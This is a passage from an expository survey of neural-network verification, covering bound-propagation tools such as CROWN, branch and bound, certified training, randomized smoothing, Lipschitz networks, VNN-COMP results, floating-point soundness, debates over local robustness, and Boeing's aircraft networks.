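Ehlers gave his triangles to a linear programming solver, which is slow on large networks. Tools such as DeepPoly and CROWN avoid the solver. They bound each ReLU with one line above and one below, then substitute backwards, layer by layer, until the bound on the output depends only on the inputs. If a unit's weighted sum $c$ can be positive or negative, any line $\alpha c$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the output bound.

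Considering both units together gives an even tighter bound. Over the whole square, $a + b \le x_1 + 1$, which limits the sum to 2 and proves the property immediately. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in their review of the field's annual contest, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, that the two best tools of 2022 both added constraints beyond those for single units. Choosing these constraints is hard because a layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs.

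### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the two-unit network, it could first split on $a$.

If $a$ is off, the sum is at most 2 whatever $b$ does, so this case needs no further work. If $a$ is on, it equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly, but $b$ still has only the limit from its triangle, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1$, so

$$a + b \le (x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3.$$

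The bound on the margin is still −0.5, so the verifier also splits on $b$, but only in this case. The sum can't exceed 2 whether $b$ is on or off, so the verifier proves the property with three cases instead of the four needed to list every combination.

Branch and bound splits the problem into parts and settles as many of them as it can with bounds that are quick to compute. For a ReLU network the method is complete, because the linear formulas become exact once every unit has a fixed state. It can still take exponential time, since each extra level of splitting may double the number of cases. A poor choice of which unit to split can therefore make an otherwise feasible proof infeasible.

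The cases are independent, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many similar calculations at once. But linear programming solvers had been hard to run on GPUs. β-CROWN avoided this problem by building the conditions from each split (such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$) into the backward substitution, so that a GPU can bound many cases together.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of $x_2$ into five slices of width 0.4, the largest possible values of $a$ and $b$ in each slice add up to 2.4, and even plain intervals are enough to prove a margin of 0.1. This resembles Zakrzewski's subdivided grid and has the same weakness. Five slices for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would make $5^{784}$ boxes. The French tool PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

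### Training a network to suit the verifier

Raghunathan and colleagues proposed training against an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do, and derived such a bound for networks with one hidden layer. Around the same time, Wong and Kolter trained deeper networks with a bound based on the triangle relaxation, and Gowal and colleagues computed their bound with plain interval arithmetic.

The interval version is the simplest. For each training image, the computer uses the whole box of permitted changes to calculate lower and upper bounds on each class's score. It then calculates the loss using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

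A change to the two-unit network shows what this does. Give $x_2$ a weight of $s$ instead of 1:

$$a = \max(0, x_1 + s x_2), \qquad b = \max(0, x_1 - s x_2).$$

For any $s$ between 0 and 1, the true smallest margin is 0.5. The interval method gives a lower bound of $0.5 - 2s$, so it fails at $s = 1$ but succeeds at $s = 0.2$, where the bound is 0.1. Reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.2 makes the network easier to verify but no more robust. It also makes the network respond only a fifth as strongly to $x_2$, so the network will make more mistakes if that input helps to tell the classes apart.

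Training for provable robustness lowers a network's ordinary accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but much more on harder data sets. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that one of Wong and Kolter's networks, trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, classified 98.11% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Brix and colleagues wrote in 2023 that networks trained for provable robustness still had severely degraded ordinary accuracy, and that most of the competition's networks had therefore not been trained this way.

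The cost remains visible in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that combines the interval loss with other training, and tried to verify each one on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, has 200. The radius is the most that any colour value may change, on a scale from 0 to 1:

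| Data set and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

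Ladner and colleagues describe these classifiers as state of the art. The best figure for CIFAR-10 is 66.04% at a radius of 2/255, which means that for about two thirds of the test images, no change of up to two brightness steps per value can alter the correct answer. The network that Bastani and colleagues tested in 2016 had an ordinary accuracy of 91.31% on the same data set. Raising the radius to 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy to about 57%.

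Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a faster verifier could raise a network's score without any retraining. At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on 1,433 of the wide network's images. If the wide network is robust on all of those, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, while the standard network's could be at most 72.6%. It is therefore unknown which network is more robust.

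### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing does not analyse the network's layers. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Cohen and colleagues introduced the version with Gaussian noise and derived the strongest known radius for Euclidean distance.

The method starts from an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$. To classify an image $x$, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. In the ideal version, with infinitely many copies,

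$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\left(f(x + \eta) = c\right),$$

where each value in the noise $\eta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is more than one half, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$.

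The result holds because two nearby images have heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies. For any $f$ that labels 99.9% of one image's copies "cat", moving the image by one standard deviation of the noise leaves that share at 98% or more.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, but Zakrzewski's formula for fuel gauges gives a lower bound from samples. If the network classifies all 4,603 noisy copies of an image as "cat", then $p$ is at least 0.999 with 99% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)$ is about 3.09, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ gives a radius of 0.77. Zakrzewski used such a sample only to bound how often the network failed, but with smoothing it supports a claim about every image within the radius.

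That claim applies only to $g$, so an adversarial example for $f$ may still exist well inside the radius, and getting the protection in operation also takes thousands of runs per image. The claim also holds only with the stated confidence. At 99%, an unlucky sample can lead to an unjustified certificate in up to one attempt in a hundred, whereas a sound verifier would never issue one. More samples reduce this risk but do little to enlarge the radius. Doubling the radius to 1.54 with the same noise would take about 14 billion copies without a single failure. Stronger noise enlarges it with less computation but makes the images harder to classify.

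In return, smoothing works on any classifier that someone can afford to run many times, whatever its size or internal design.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Another approach returns to the Lipschitz constant. For AlexNet, multiplying the layers' norms had given a useless bound of about 793,000. Researchers can instead design every layer so that it never stretches distances, which keeps the product at most 1. The gap between two scores then shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change to the input, so a lead of 0.6 guarantees the label within a distance of 0.42. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, one run of such a network certifies its answer. Training is now the difficult part, because it is hard to give the correct class a large lead without stretching distances.

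This design has produced the largest certified networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes models that reach billions of parameters and claims the best results on nearly every measure for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. One exception is certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, where a 136-million-parameter network from 2022 still leads with 49.0%. When the LipNeXt team trained larger models on extra data, ordinary accuracy improved but certified accuracy fell.

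The 49.0% is not directly comparable with Kaulen's 66.04%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 1.95/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 108/255. A certificate at that distance therefore covers nearly all of Kaulen's box. It is considerably harder to obtain because it also covers changes outside the box, such as altering a single value by 108/255.

### A yearly competition

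By 2020 there were many verifiers, but each had been tested on its own choice of problems, so users could hardly tell which was best. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began that year as a friendly comparison without a winner. Teams used their own computers, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so their running times were hardly comparable.

From 2021 the organizers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with standard file formats for networks and properties. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related questions form a benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 (100 until 2022), and no answer scores zero. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. Tools are ranked by their total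 score over all benchmarks.

The organizers usually don't know the right answers, so in 2021 they settled disagreements between tools by majority vote. This meant that a lone tool with the right answer could lose points. Since 2022, a tool that claims a property is false has had to supply an input that violates it.

| Year | Entrants | Scored benchmarks | Largest network, in parameters | Winner |
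|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 855,600 | None |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | 42 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 | 138 million | α,β-CROWN |

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 25 benchmarks in two tracks. The regular track contained the benchmarks that at least half the entrants voted for, and the extended track contained the rest.

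The winning tools soon became similar. Every team used CPUs in 2020, but the top three tools in 2022 all ran on GPUs. All three also used branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which combines the α and β versions of CROWN described above, still led in 2026. It correctly solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%.

Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 97% of the winner's score. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. One of them, Stanley Bak, is also one of the competition's organizers. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the regular track, which is reassuring for AI-written code, although the competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

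Kaulen entered a basic tool, SuperSimple, to measure the benefit of more elaborate methods. It runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then runs α-CROWN once, without any splitting. It solved 46% of the problems, mostly by finding counterexamples. It proved only 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. The comparison slightly exaggerates the value of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that simple bounds could solve.

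Progress is clearest on the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu. The 2026 competition included all ten of its properties, the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. In 2017, Reluplex had taken hours or days to solve some of these and had failed to solve others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

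### What the benchmarks contain

At first the competition was mostly about images. These are the scored benchmarks by subject, with only the regular track for 2026:

| Year | Image robustness | ACAS Xu | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 10 | 1 | 13 |

Image robustness fell from 80% of the benchmarks to 42% in 2026. The 2026 figure depends on some judgement, because it includes an object detector, a classifier tested with slight camera movements and another tested on sheared digits, none of which is the plain pixel-by-pixel problem. A benchmark that rewrites older questions to make them harder counts as "other", although it draws on both ACAS Xu and image networks. By number of questions, images make up 34% of the regular track and ACAS Xu 6%. Another 32% comes from a single benchmark on classifying sentences, for example to recognize when a user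 asks whether a chatbot is human.

Other benchmarks concern the stability of a drone's controller, the limits of a power grid and predictions about database queries. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One property to be checked is monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when a sensor reading changes. Two of the six benchmarks in the extended track test the ACAS Xu networks for new kinds of properties. One tests monotonicity, and the leading tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties.

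Several benchmarks exist only to test the verifiers. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that verification is NP-complete. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and lost points on one question, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, lost points on eight. Tools can lose points for a missing or invalid counterexample as well as for a false proof.

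Such tests are needed because an ordinary benchmark may not reveal that a tool is unsound. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the Australian tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, so a tool that reported every image as robust would probably have scored the same as ACT. ACT's score is therefore weak evidence of a real advance, though it may have made one.

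### How large is large?

The largest network in the competition grew about 160-fold in two years, to 138 million parameters, and the maximum has not risen since. That network is VGG16, which Huang and colleagues could only partly search in 2016. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's properties for VGG16, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A proof for a huge network may be easy if the permitted input changes are tiny, because nearly every ReLU then stays in one state. Brix and colleagues list verifying fairly small networks that were not trained with verification in mind as an unsolved challenge. The type of network also matters. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their designers used fewer layers and replaced one standard component to make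 verification feasible. The transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Large language models are far beyond this range. By 2025, the largest with published sizes had about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters narrow the gap to about a thousandfold, but only for image classifiers designed from the start to be certifiable. *Lipschitz Thinking* also distinguishes attention layers, the central component of language models, from the standard layers that always have a finite Lipschitz constant.

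### Proofs about numbers that computers round

Nearly all of these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to find inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims and to construct networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

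To account for rounding error, several verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so their bounds reliably contain the exact real-number output. Szász and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the bounds should instead cover the output of the program that runs in practice, which can differ from the exact value.

The difference that rounding makes depends on the numerical precision and the order of operations, which descriptions of the network don't specify. In single precision, a common format with about seven digits, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. In double precision, both orders give 1. A network adds up thousands of terms, and their order can vary with the processor, the software library and even the number of images the network processes at once.

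Szász and colleagues built modified versions of an MNIST network that behaved normally under some of these conditions and misclassified almost everything under others. One version scored 98.11% on a GPU when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. They tested ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN, on the networks. All ten missed the harmful behaviour in two networks, one sensitive to precision and the other to the order of addition, but caught it in an easier case.

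These networks were sabotaged, and one of the two that fooled every verifier never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores by far less than the margin of a proof that succeeds comfortably. The result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source or the proof succeeds only narrowly.

Szász and colleagues described conditions under which a sound verifier is possible, though they did not offer one. If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, a verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding rules, and its bounds will hold for the program. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. A flight computer that runs one unchanging routine could meet such conditions more easily than a data centre, where the order of addition may vary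 from run to run. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) has since examined the question for Lipschitz certificates. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but Szász and colleagues did not test it.

The competition has also changed its rules on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organizers ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because a borderline case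 may still come out differently on another machine. They would eventually like verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would guard against bugs in the verifier, but they would apply to the deployed network only if they also modelled the arithmetic of the machine that runs it.

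## Who changed direction, and whether local robustness was the right aim

Huchette and colleagues put aviation first and adversarial examples second, but they leave open whether aviation researchers turned to image classifiers or other people arrived with a different problem. The author lists, affiliations and citations in the main early papers mostly support the second explanation. Critics have also attacked the choice of local robustness as a problem on several grounds.

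### Newcomers with their own tools

The first solver-based work after the discovery of adversarial examples included the linear-programming measure of robustness and the tools DLV, Reluplex and Planet. Two other papers used mixed-integer programming. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) checked controllers, and *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) measured how much disturbance a network can tolerate.

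| Work | Where the authors worked | Main tests | Cites Pulina and Tacchella | Cites Szegedy or Goodfellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming measure | Microsoft Research, Stanford and others | Images | No | Yes |
| DLV | Oxford | Images | Yes | Yes |
| Katz and colleagues (Reluplex) | Stanford | Aircraft advisories | Yes | Yes |
| Planet | Bremen | Vehicle collisions, digits | Yes | No |
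| Cheng and colleagues | fortiss, Munich | Digits, a game, simulated traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | Imperial College London | Controllers | No | No |

None of the six papers cites Zakrzewski, Schumann or Thrun. Four cite Pulina and Tacchella. Four cite Szegedy or Goodfellow, and the other two cite later papers on adversarial examples. Nobody who wrote the six papers had worked on the fuel gauges or on NASA's F-15 controller.

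About a third of the references in Lomuscio and Maganti's paper are about swarms and other systems of many interacting agents, which Lomuscio had studied before. DLV and Reluplex both appeared in 2017 at Computer Aided Verification, the formal-methods conference where Pulina and Tacchella had presented their tool in 2010. Intel paid for part of the work on Reluplex.

Julian and Kochenderfer come closest to being aviation researchers who changed direction, but their earlier subject was collision avoidance, and they still intended their networks for aircraft. At least one researcher, Panagiotis Kouvaros, moved the other way. He had written about swarms with Lomuscio and later led a study of neural networks in aircraft. Aerospace companies also kept funding research. Thales Canada, Bell Textron, CAE and Bombardier supported *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon,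 Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers from 2015 to 2020.

Publication counts also fit the arrival of newcomers. Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019), in *Formal methods and software engineering for DL*, a survey from Huawei's research centre in Paris, found about two papers a year on the safety of neural networks from 2003 to 2014, then three in 2015, seven in 2016, sixteen in 2017 and nine in 2018. The drop in 2018 is probably an artifact of how they searched.

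This evidence is modest, because the six papers are not a random sample, none of them dates from 2018, and researchers can know a work without citing it. Still, if the newcomers had been continuing the aviation research, at least one of them would probably have cited it. The closest works they cite are a 2015 paper on certifying adaptive systems, cited by Cheng and colleagues, and a 2003 paper on safety criteria for neural networks, cited by Lomuscio and Maganti.

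When the newcomers' methods resemble older ones, a shared source often explains the resemblance better than rediscovery does. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the norms of the layers as Zakrzewski had, but this is textbook mathematics. Cheng and colleagues computed ranges for the units much as Thrun had, and they cited the 1977 paper that introduced abstract interpretation, a way of analysing ordinary programs with sets of values.

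Some of the apparent continuity is a confusion of terms. Hains and colleagues discuss a Lyapunov analysis of a learning network, by the same group that analysed flight controllers. They mistakenly write that stability in this theory "amounts to the absence of adversarial examples". A Lyapunov function can show that the weights settle during learning, but they may settle on values that leave the network with many adversarial examples.

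### Proofs around single inputs

A local robustness proof covers only a box around one input. For an MNIST image and a radius of 0.1, that box takes up at most $0.2^{784}$ of the space of possible images, or about $10^{-548}$. Proofs for all 10,000 test images would together cover at most $10^{-544}$. Most images outside the boxes are noise that the network doesn't need to classify. But new handwriting also lies outside them, since two people's 3s nearly always differ by more than 0.1 in some pixel.

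The verifier proves something about each box, and statistics can provide an estimate for inputs outside the boxes. If new images come from the same source as the test images, a certified accuracy measured on 10,000 test images should be accurate to within about one percentage point. Like Zakrzewski's random tests, this estimate assumes that the samples resemble the inputs the network will receive in service.

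Gariel and colleagues, who worked on detecting other aircraft with cameras, wrote that a certifiable system would need global robustness instead. No useful classifier can be globally robust in the literal sense. Any MNIST image can be turned into any other in ten steps that each change every pixel by at most 0.1. If every possible image were robust at that radius, the label could not change at any step, so all images would have the same label.

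A workable definition has to make an exception for the boundaries between classes. Katz and colleagues did this by limiting how far the scores may move. Cheng and colleagues left out inputs about which the network is unsure. They considered every input that the network assigns to class $m$ with a probability at least $\alpha$ times that of any other class, and looked for the smallest change that lets a chosen number of rivals catch up:

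$$\Phi_m = \min_{a,\,\epsilon} \sum_i |\epsilon_i|,$$

where $a$ is such an input and $\epsilon$ is the change. Because both vary, the result holds for every confident input in the domain, not just for a test set.

A probability ratio of $\alpha$ corresponds to a lead of $\ln \alpha$ in the scores. Suppose there are two classes and the first leads by $4x$, where $x$ is the only input. With $\alpha$ = 2, the lead must be at least 0.69, so $x$ is at least 0.17 and must fall by at least that much to produce a tie. With $\alpha$ = 1, an input may already lie on the boundary, and $\Phi_m$ is zero.

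For a game-playing network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden units, raising $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 1.7 raised $\Phi_m$ from 0.15 to 1.27, and each calculation took less than half a second. For a simulated highway driving network with 60 inputs and 70 hidden units, the calculation took about 37 minutes, even with 360 parallel threads. On MNIST, Cheng and colleagues reported only checks around single images, for networks with up to 200 hidden units. They admitted that the global calculation sometimes scaled only when they set $\alpha$ high, which excludes more of the inputs. Researchers therefore aimed for local robustness partly because of what solvers could handle.

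### Small changes and the failures seen in use

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, so has no reason to limit the change to a few brightness steps per pixel.

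For some systems, an attacker is implausible. Gariel and colleagues pointed out that nobody can systematically alter large parts of an aircraft camera's image of the sky. Road signs are easier to alter. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a one-pixel change that makes a network classify a red traffic light as green "arguably an artificial example", but add that some cars have misread signs that people had physically altered.

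Without an attacker, the box is an odd description of what can go wrong. Moving a thin black line sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values by nearly 1, so a shift that no reader would notice lies far outside a radius of 0.1. The box also contains precisely arranged noise that no camera is likely to produce. Cheng and colleagues noted that their bounds do not generally cover scaling or rotation. Meng and colleagues mention weather and blur but treat them as no different from adversarial examples in formal analysis. The property does have the same form in both cases, but a proof about small independent pixel changes does not cover fog.

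Verification can handle such changes if the input set describes them. To check rotation, for instance, one can put the formula that rotates the image in front of the network and let the angle be the only input. The input set is then a range of angles instead of a box with 784 dimensions. Zakrzewski had similarly put a model of the tank's sensors in front of the fuel gauge. However, the verifier must also bound the rotation formula, and somebody has to decide which transformations matter.

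The box is also directly useful wherever engineers can limit the error of each input. Cheng and colleagues proposed treating the bound as a contract, in which the network tolerates errors up to a stated size and the sensor's designers guarantee that its errors stay below that size. The network and sensor teams can then work separately. This suits a few measured quantities better than a photograph, because the designer of a pressure sensor can state its maximum error, while photographs vary mainly with the scene.

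Many researchers would defend local robustness as a minimum requirement, since a network that fails on tiny changes can hardly be trusted with large ones. That is reasonable for systems that someone may attack. For other systems it may be the wrong minimum, since random noise barely affected even the fragile networks of 2013. Losing accuracy on unaltered inputs also matters more for those systems. Kaulen's CIFAR-10 classifier with the highest certified accuracy makes nearly 800 more mistakes per 10,000 unaltered images than the fragile network from 2016, although the two differ in more than their training. If nobody attacks the system, such a loss could easily outweigh the benefit of robustness.

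### Stable but wrong

A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign on every image in the box gives a stable but dangerous answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang partly address this objection by defining local robustness against the true label, so a misclassified image fails at once. They use a separate term, the maximal safe radius, for the distance over which the network's own answer stays the same. Certified accuracy also counts misclassified images as failures.

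Neither definition helps once the network is in service, because nobody supplies the true label and a verifier could establish only that the current answer is stable. Stability around a known mistake is still of some use as information. If the safe radius is large, neither small sensor errors nor averaging several slightly different readings will correct the answer. An engineer who finds such a case in testing knows that the fault lies in what the network has learned.

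### Other properties

Researchers could have spent more effort on specifications other than local robustness, and some worked on them from the beginning. Lomuscio and Maganti trained a network to balance a pendulum on a moving cart. For each state, the network estimated the future reward from pushing the cart left or right. They used Gurobi to check whether the network broke a rule about which push should score higher for any state in a given region.

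In three of the four checks, Gurobi proved that no state broke the rule. The fourth check required that, when the cart was near the left end of its track, the estimated reward for pushing right be at least 10 points higher than for pushing left. Gurobi found a state that broke this rule in less than a second. Lomuscio and Maganti concluded that the controller pushed in the wrong direction, but the violation alone shows only that the margin was below 10. The controller could still have favored pushing right by, for example, 5 points. They had chosen the thresholds of 10 and 100 themselves, so even for a pendulum the specification involved some guesswork.

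They also tried the method on networks that classify news articles and MNIST digits, but wrote that this kind of analysis was "not applicable" to those problems. They could only search for an input that produced an output they already knew to be possible. Hains and colleagues made a similar point about Reluplex, whose aircraft system had a clear safety specification that image recognition lacks. They called stability analysis a "partial substitute" for full specification and verification.

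The focus on robustness therefore had a practical cause, but it also made the research narrow. Tambon and colleagues found little variety in the data sets and models that researchers used, even in work meant to support certification.

It is harder to show that the focus on robustness slowed work on other properties. Meng and colleagues think that progress on robustness encouraged work on fairness, monotonicity and other properties, but their survey covers only robustness, so it can't measure this. The same tools do work for other properties, because a solver that can handle one set of linear constraints on inputs and outputs can handle another. By 2026, most benchmarks in the regular track of the field's competition concerned something other than image robustness.

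Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe two further extensions. Backward analysis starts from a set of outputs and looks for the inputs that lead to them. Quantitative verification calculates the share of inputs for which a property holds. For example, if the property is that the two-unit network's margin, $2.5 - (a + b)$, is at least 1 over the whole square, an ordinary verifier would report only that the property is false. A quantitative verifier would also report that the margin is at least 1 on about 86% of the square.

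A richer specification can also connect a network to the machine it controls. In *Vehicle* (2025), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues verified a network that keeps a simulated car on a straight road in a crosswind. Let $p$ be the car's distance from the centre, $v$ its sideways velocity and $w$ the wind, with primes for the next time step. The car moves according to

$$p' = p + v + w', \qquad v' = v + f(s', s),$$

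where $f$ is the network and $s$ and $s'$ are the last two sensor readings. The road's edges are 3 metres from the centre, each reading may be wrong by 0.25, and the wind may change by at most 1 per step. The network has to satisfy

$$|f(s', s) + 2s' - s| < 1.25$$

for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25.

The proof shows that $|p + v + w| < 2$ at every step. This is true at the start, when all three are zero. If it is true now, a change of 1 in the wind leaves $|p'| < 3$, so the car is still on the road. At the next step, the sum $p' + v' + w'$ equals $2p' - p + f(s', s)$. Replacing the positions with sensor readings adds an error of at most 0.75, so the sum's absolute value stays below 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, and the same argument applies to every later step. A neural network verifier checks the inequality for $f$, and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, checks the rest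 of the argument.

This guarantee covers the car's whole journey rather than small changes to one input. But the specification was available only because the problem was easy. The inequality requires the network to stay close to $s - 2s'$, and a controller that used this formula directly would also keep the car on the road. Engineers usually want a network when they have no such formula.

### Guarantees for general AI

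The missing specification is also central to a dispute about more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building such systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under that model. Two of the paper's co-authors, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had also written a 2015 paper on research priorities that Lomuscio and Maganti cite.

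Zakrzewski had all three parts for his fuel gauge: a simulated tank, a permitted error and a method for calculating bounds. Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose assistant. Whoever built one would have to define harm for requests about medicine, finance, software and every other subject, and predict what people would do with the answers. Local robustness is a poor substitute, because adding the word "not" to an instruction is a tiny change that should alter the response, while two requests for the same dangerous information may share almost no words.

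In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs concern symbols and models, so they give no strong guarantees about the physical world. He thought the most serious threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model well enough. Supporters of verification can reply that a useful specification need not cover everything. For example, it could require a power grid controller to keep voltages within fixed limits, whatever else the controller does. This reply is convincing for systems with a narrow task and a good physical model, but much weaker for an assistant whose effects depend on how people use its answers.

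Gariel and colleagues met the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They wanted an aircraft detector to work well in all weather, but thought this requirement was difficult or impossible to state formally. An earlier project had fully verified a vision network, but it had to model the whole scene and how the camera formed its image, which Gariel's team thought impractical for the open sky. They instead proposed measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of missed aircraft in particular weather or at particular distances, which engineers would check using separately collected test-flight data.

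## Aircraft vision networks and certification rules, 2020–2026

Gariel and colleagues settled for test-flight targets, while other teams, working with Boeing and Airbus, applied formal verification to aircraft networks, mostly to check local robustness. Regulators and standards bodies were also drafting the documents that will determine how much a formal proof helps a manufacturer.

### Boeing's obstacle detector and landing monitor

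In 2021, Kouvaros and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing checked two networks that Boeing developed for a US defence research programme. Their verifier, Venus, is sound and complete. Like the mixed-integer methods of 2017, it passes the problem to Gurobi.

One network identifies obstacles in camera images. Boeing trained it only on ground vehicles and people, and wanted it to report anything else, such as another airplane, as a novel object. The network calculates a confidence for each known class. It reports a vehicle or a person if the confidence reaches a threshold, and a novel object otherwise. The thresholds were a compromise, with a false alarm rate of 20% and an overall error rate of 30%.

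Each image has 255 × 255 pixels with three colour values, which makes 195,075 inputs, and the network has roughly 100,000 units. At first Venus ran out of memory or time before it could even write down the constraints. The team rewrote this step to exploit the fact that a unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer before. They then gave Venus 20 correctly classified images and up to two hours for each question:

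| Largest change per colour value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Kouvaros and colleagues call the network robust to the smallest of these changes, but an ordinary camera could not record them. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the 256 brightness levels of an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so at a radius of 0.0001 or 0.001 the box contains no 8-bit image except the original. At 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, Venus proved robustness for none of the images and found counterexamples for half of them. In one counterexample, the network reported a vehicle as a novel object, which is a fairly harmless mistake because the system would still report an obstacle.

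The other network is used to decide when an aircraft should abandon a landing at an airport without a control tower. Instead of images, it takes eight numbers that give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of a vehicle on the ground, and it outputs the probability that they will collide. If the probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft breaks off the landing and tries again. Boeing trained the network in a simulator, with a Cessna 208 as the aircraft.

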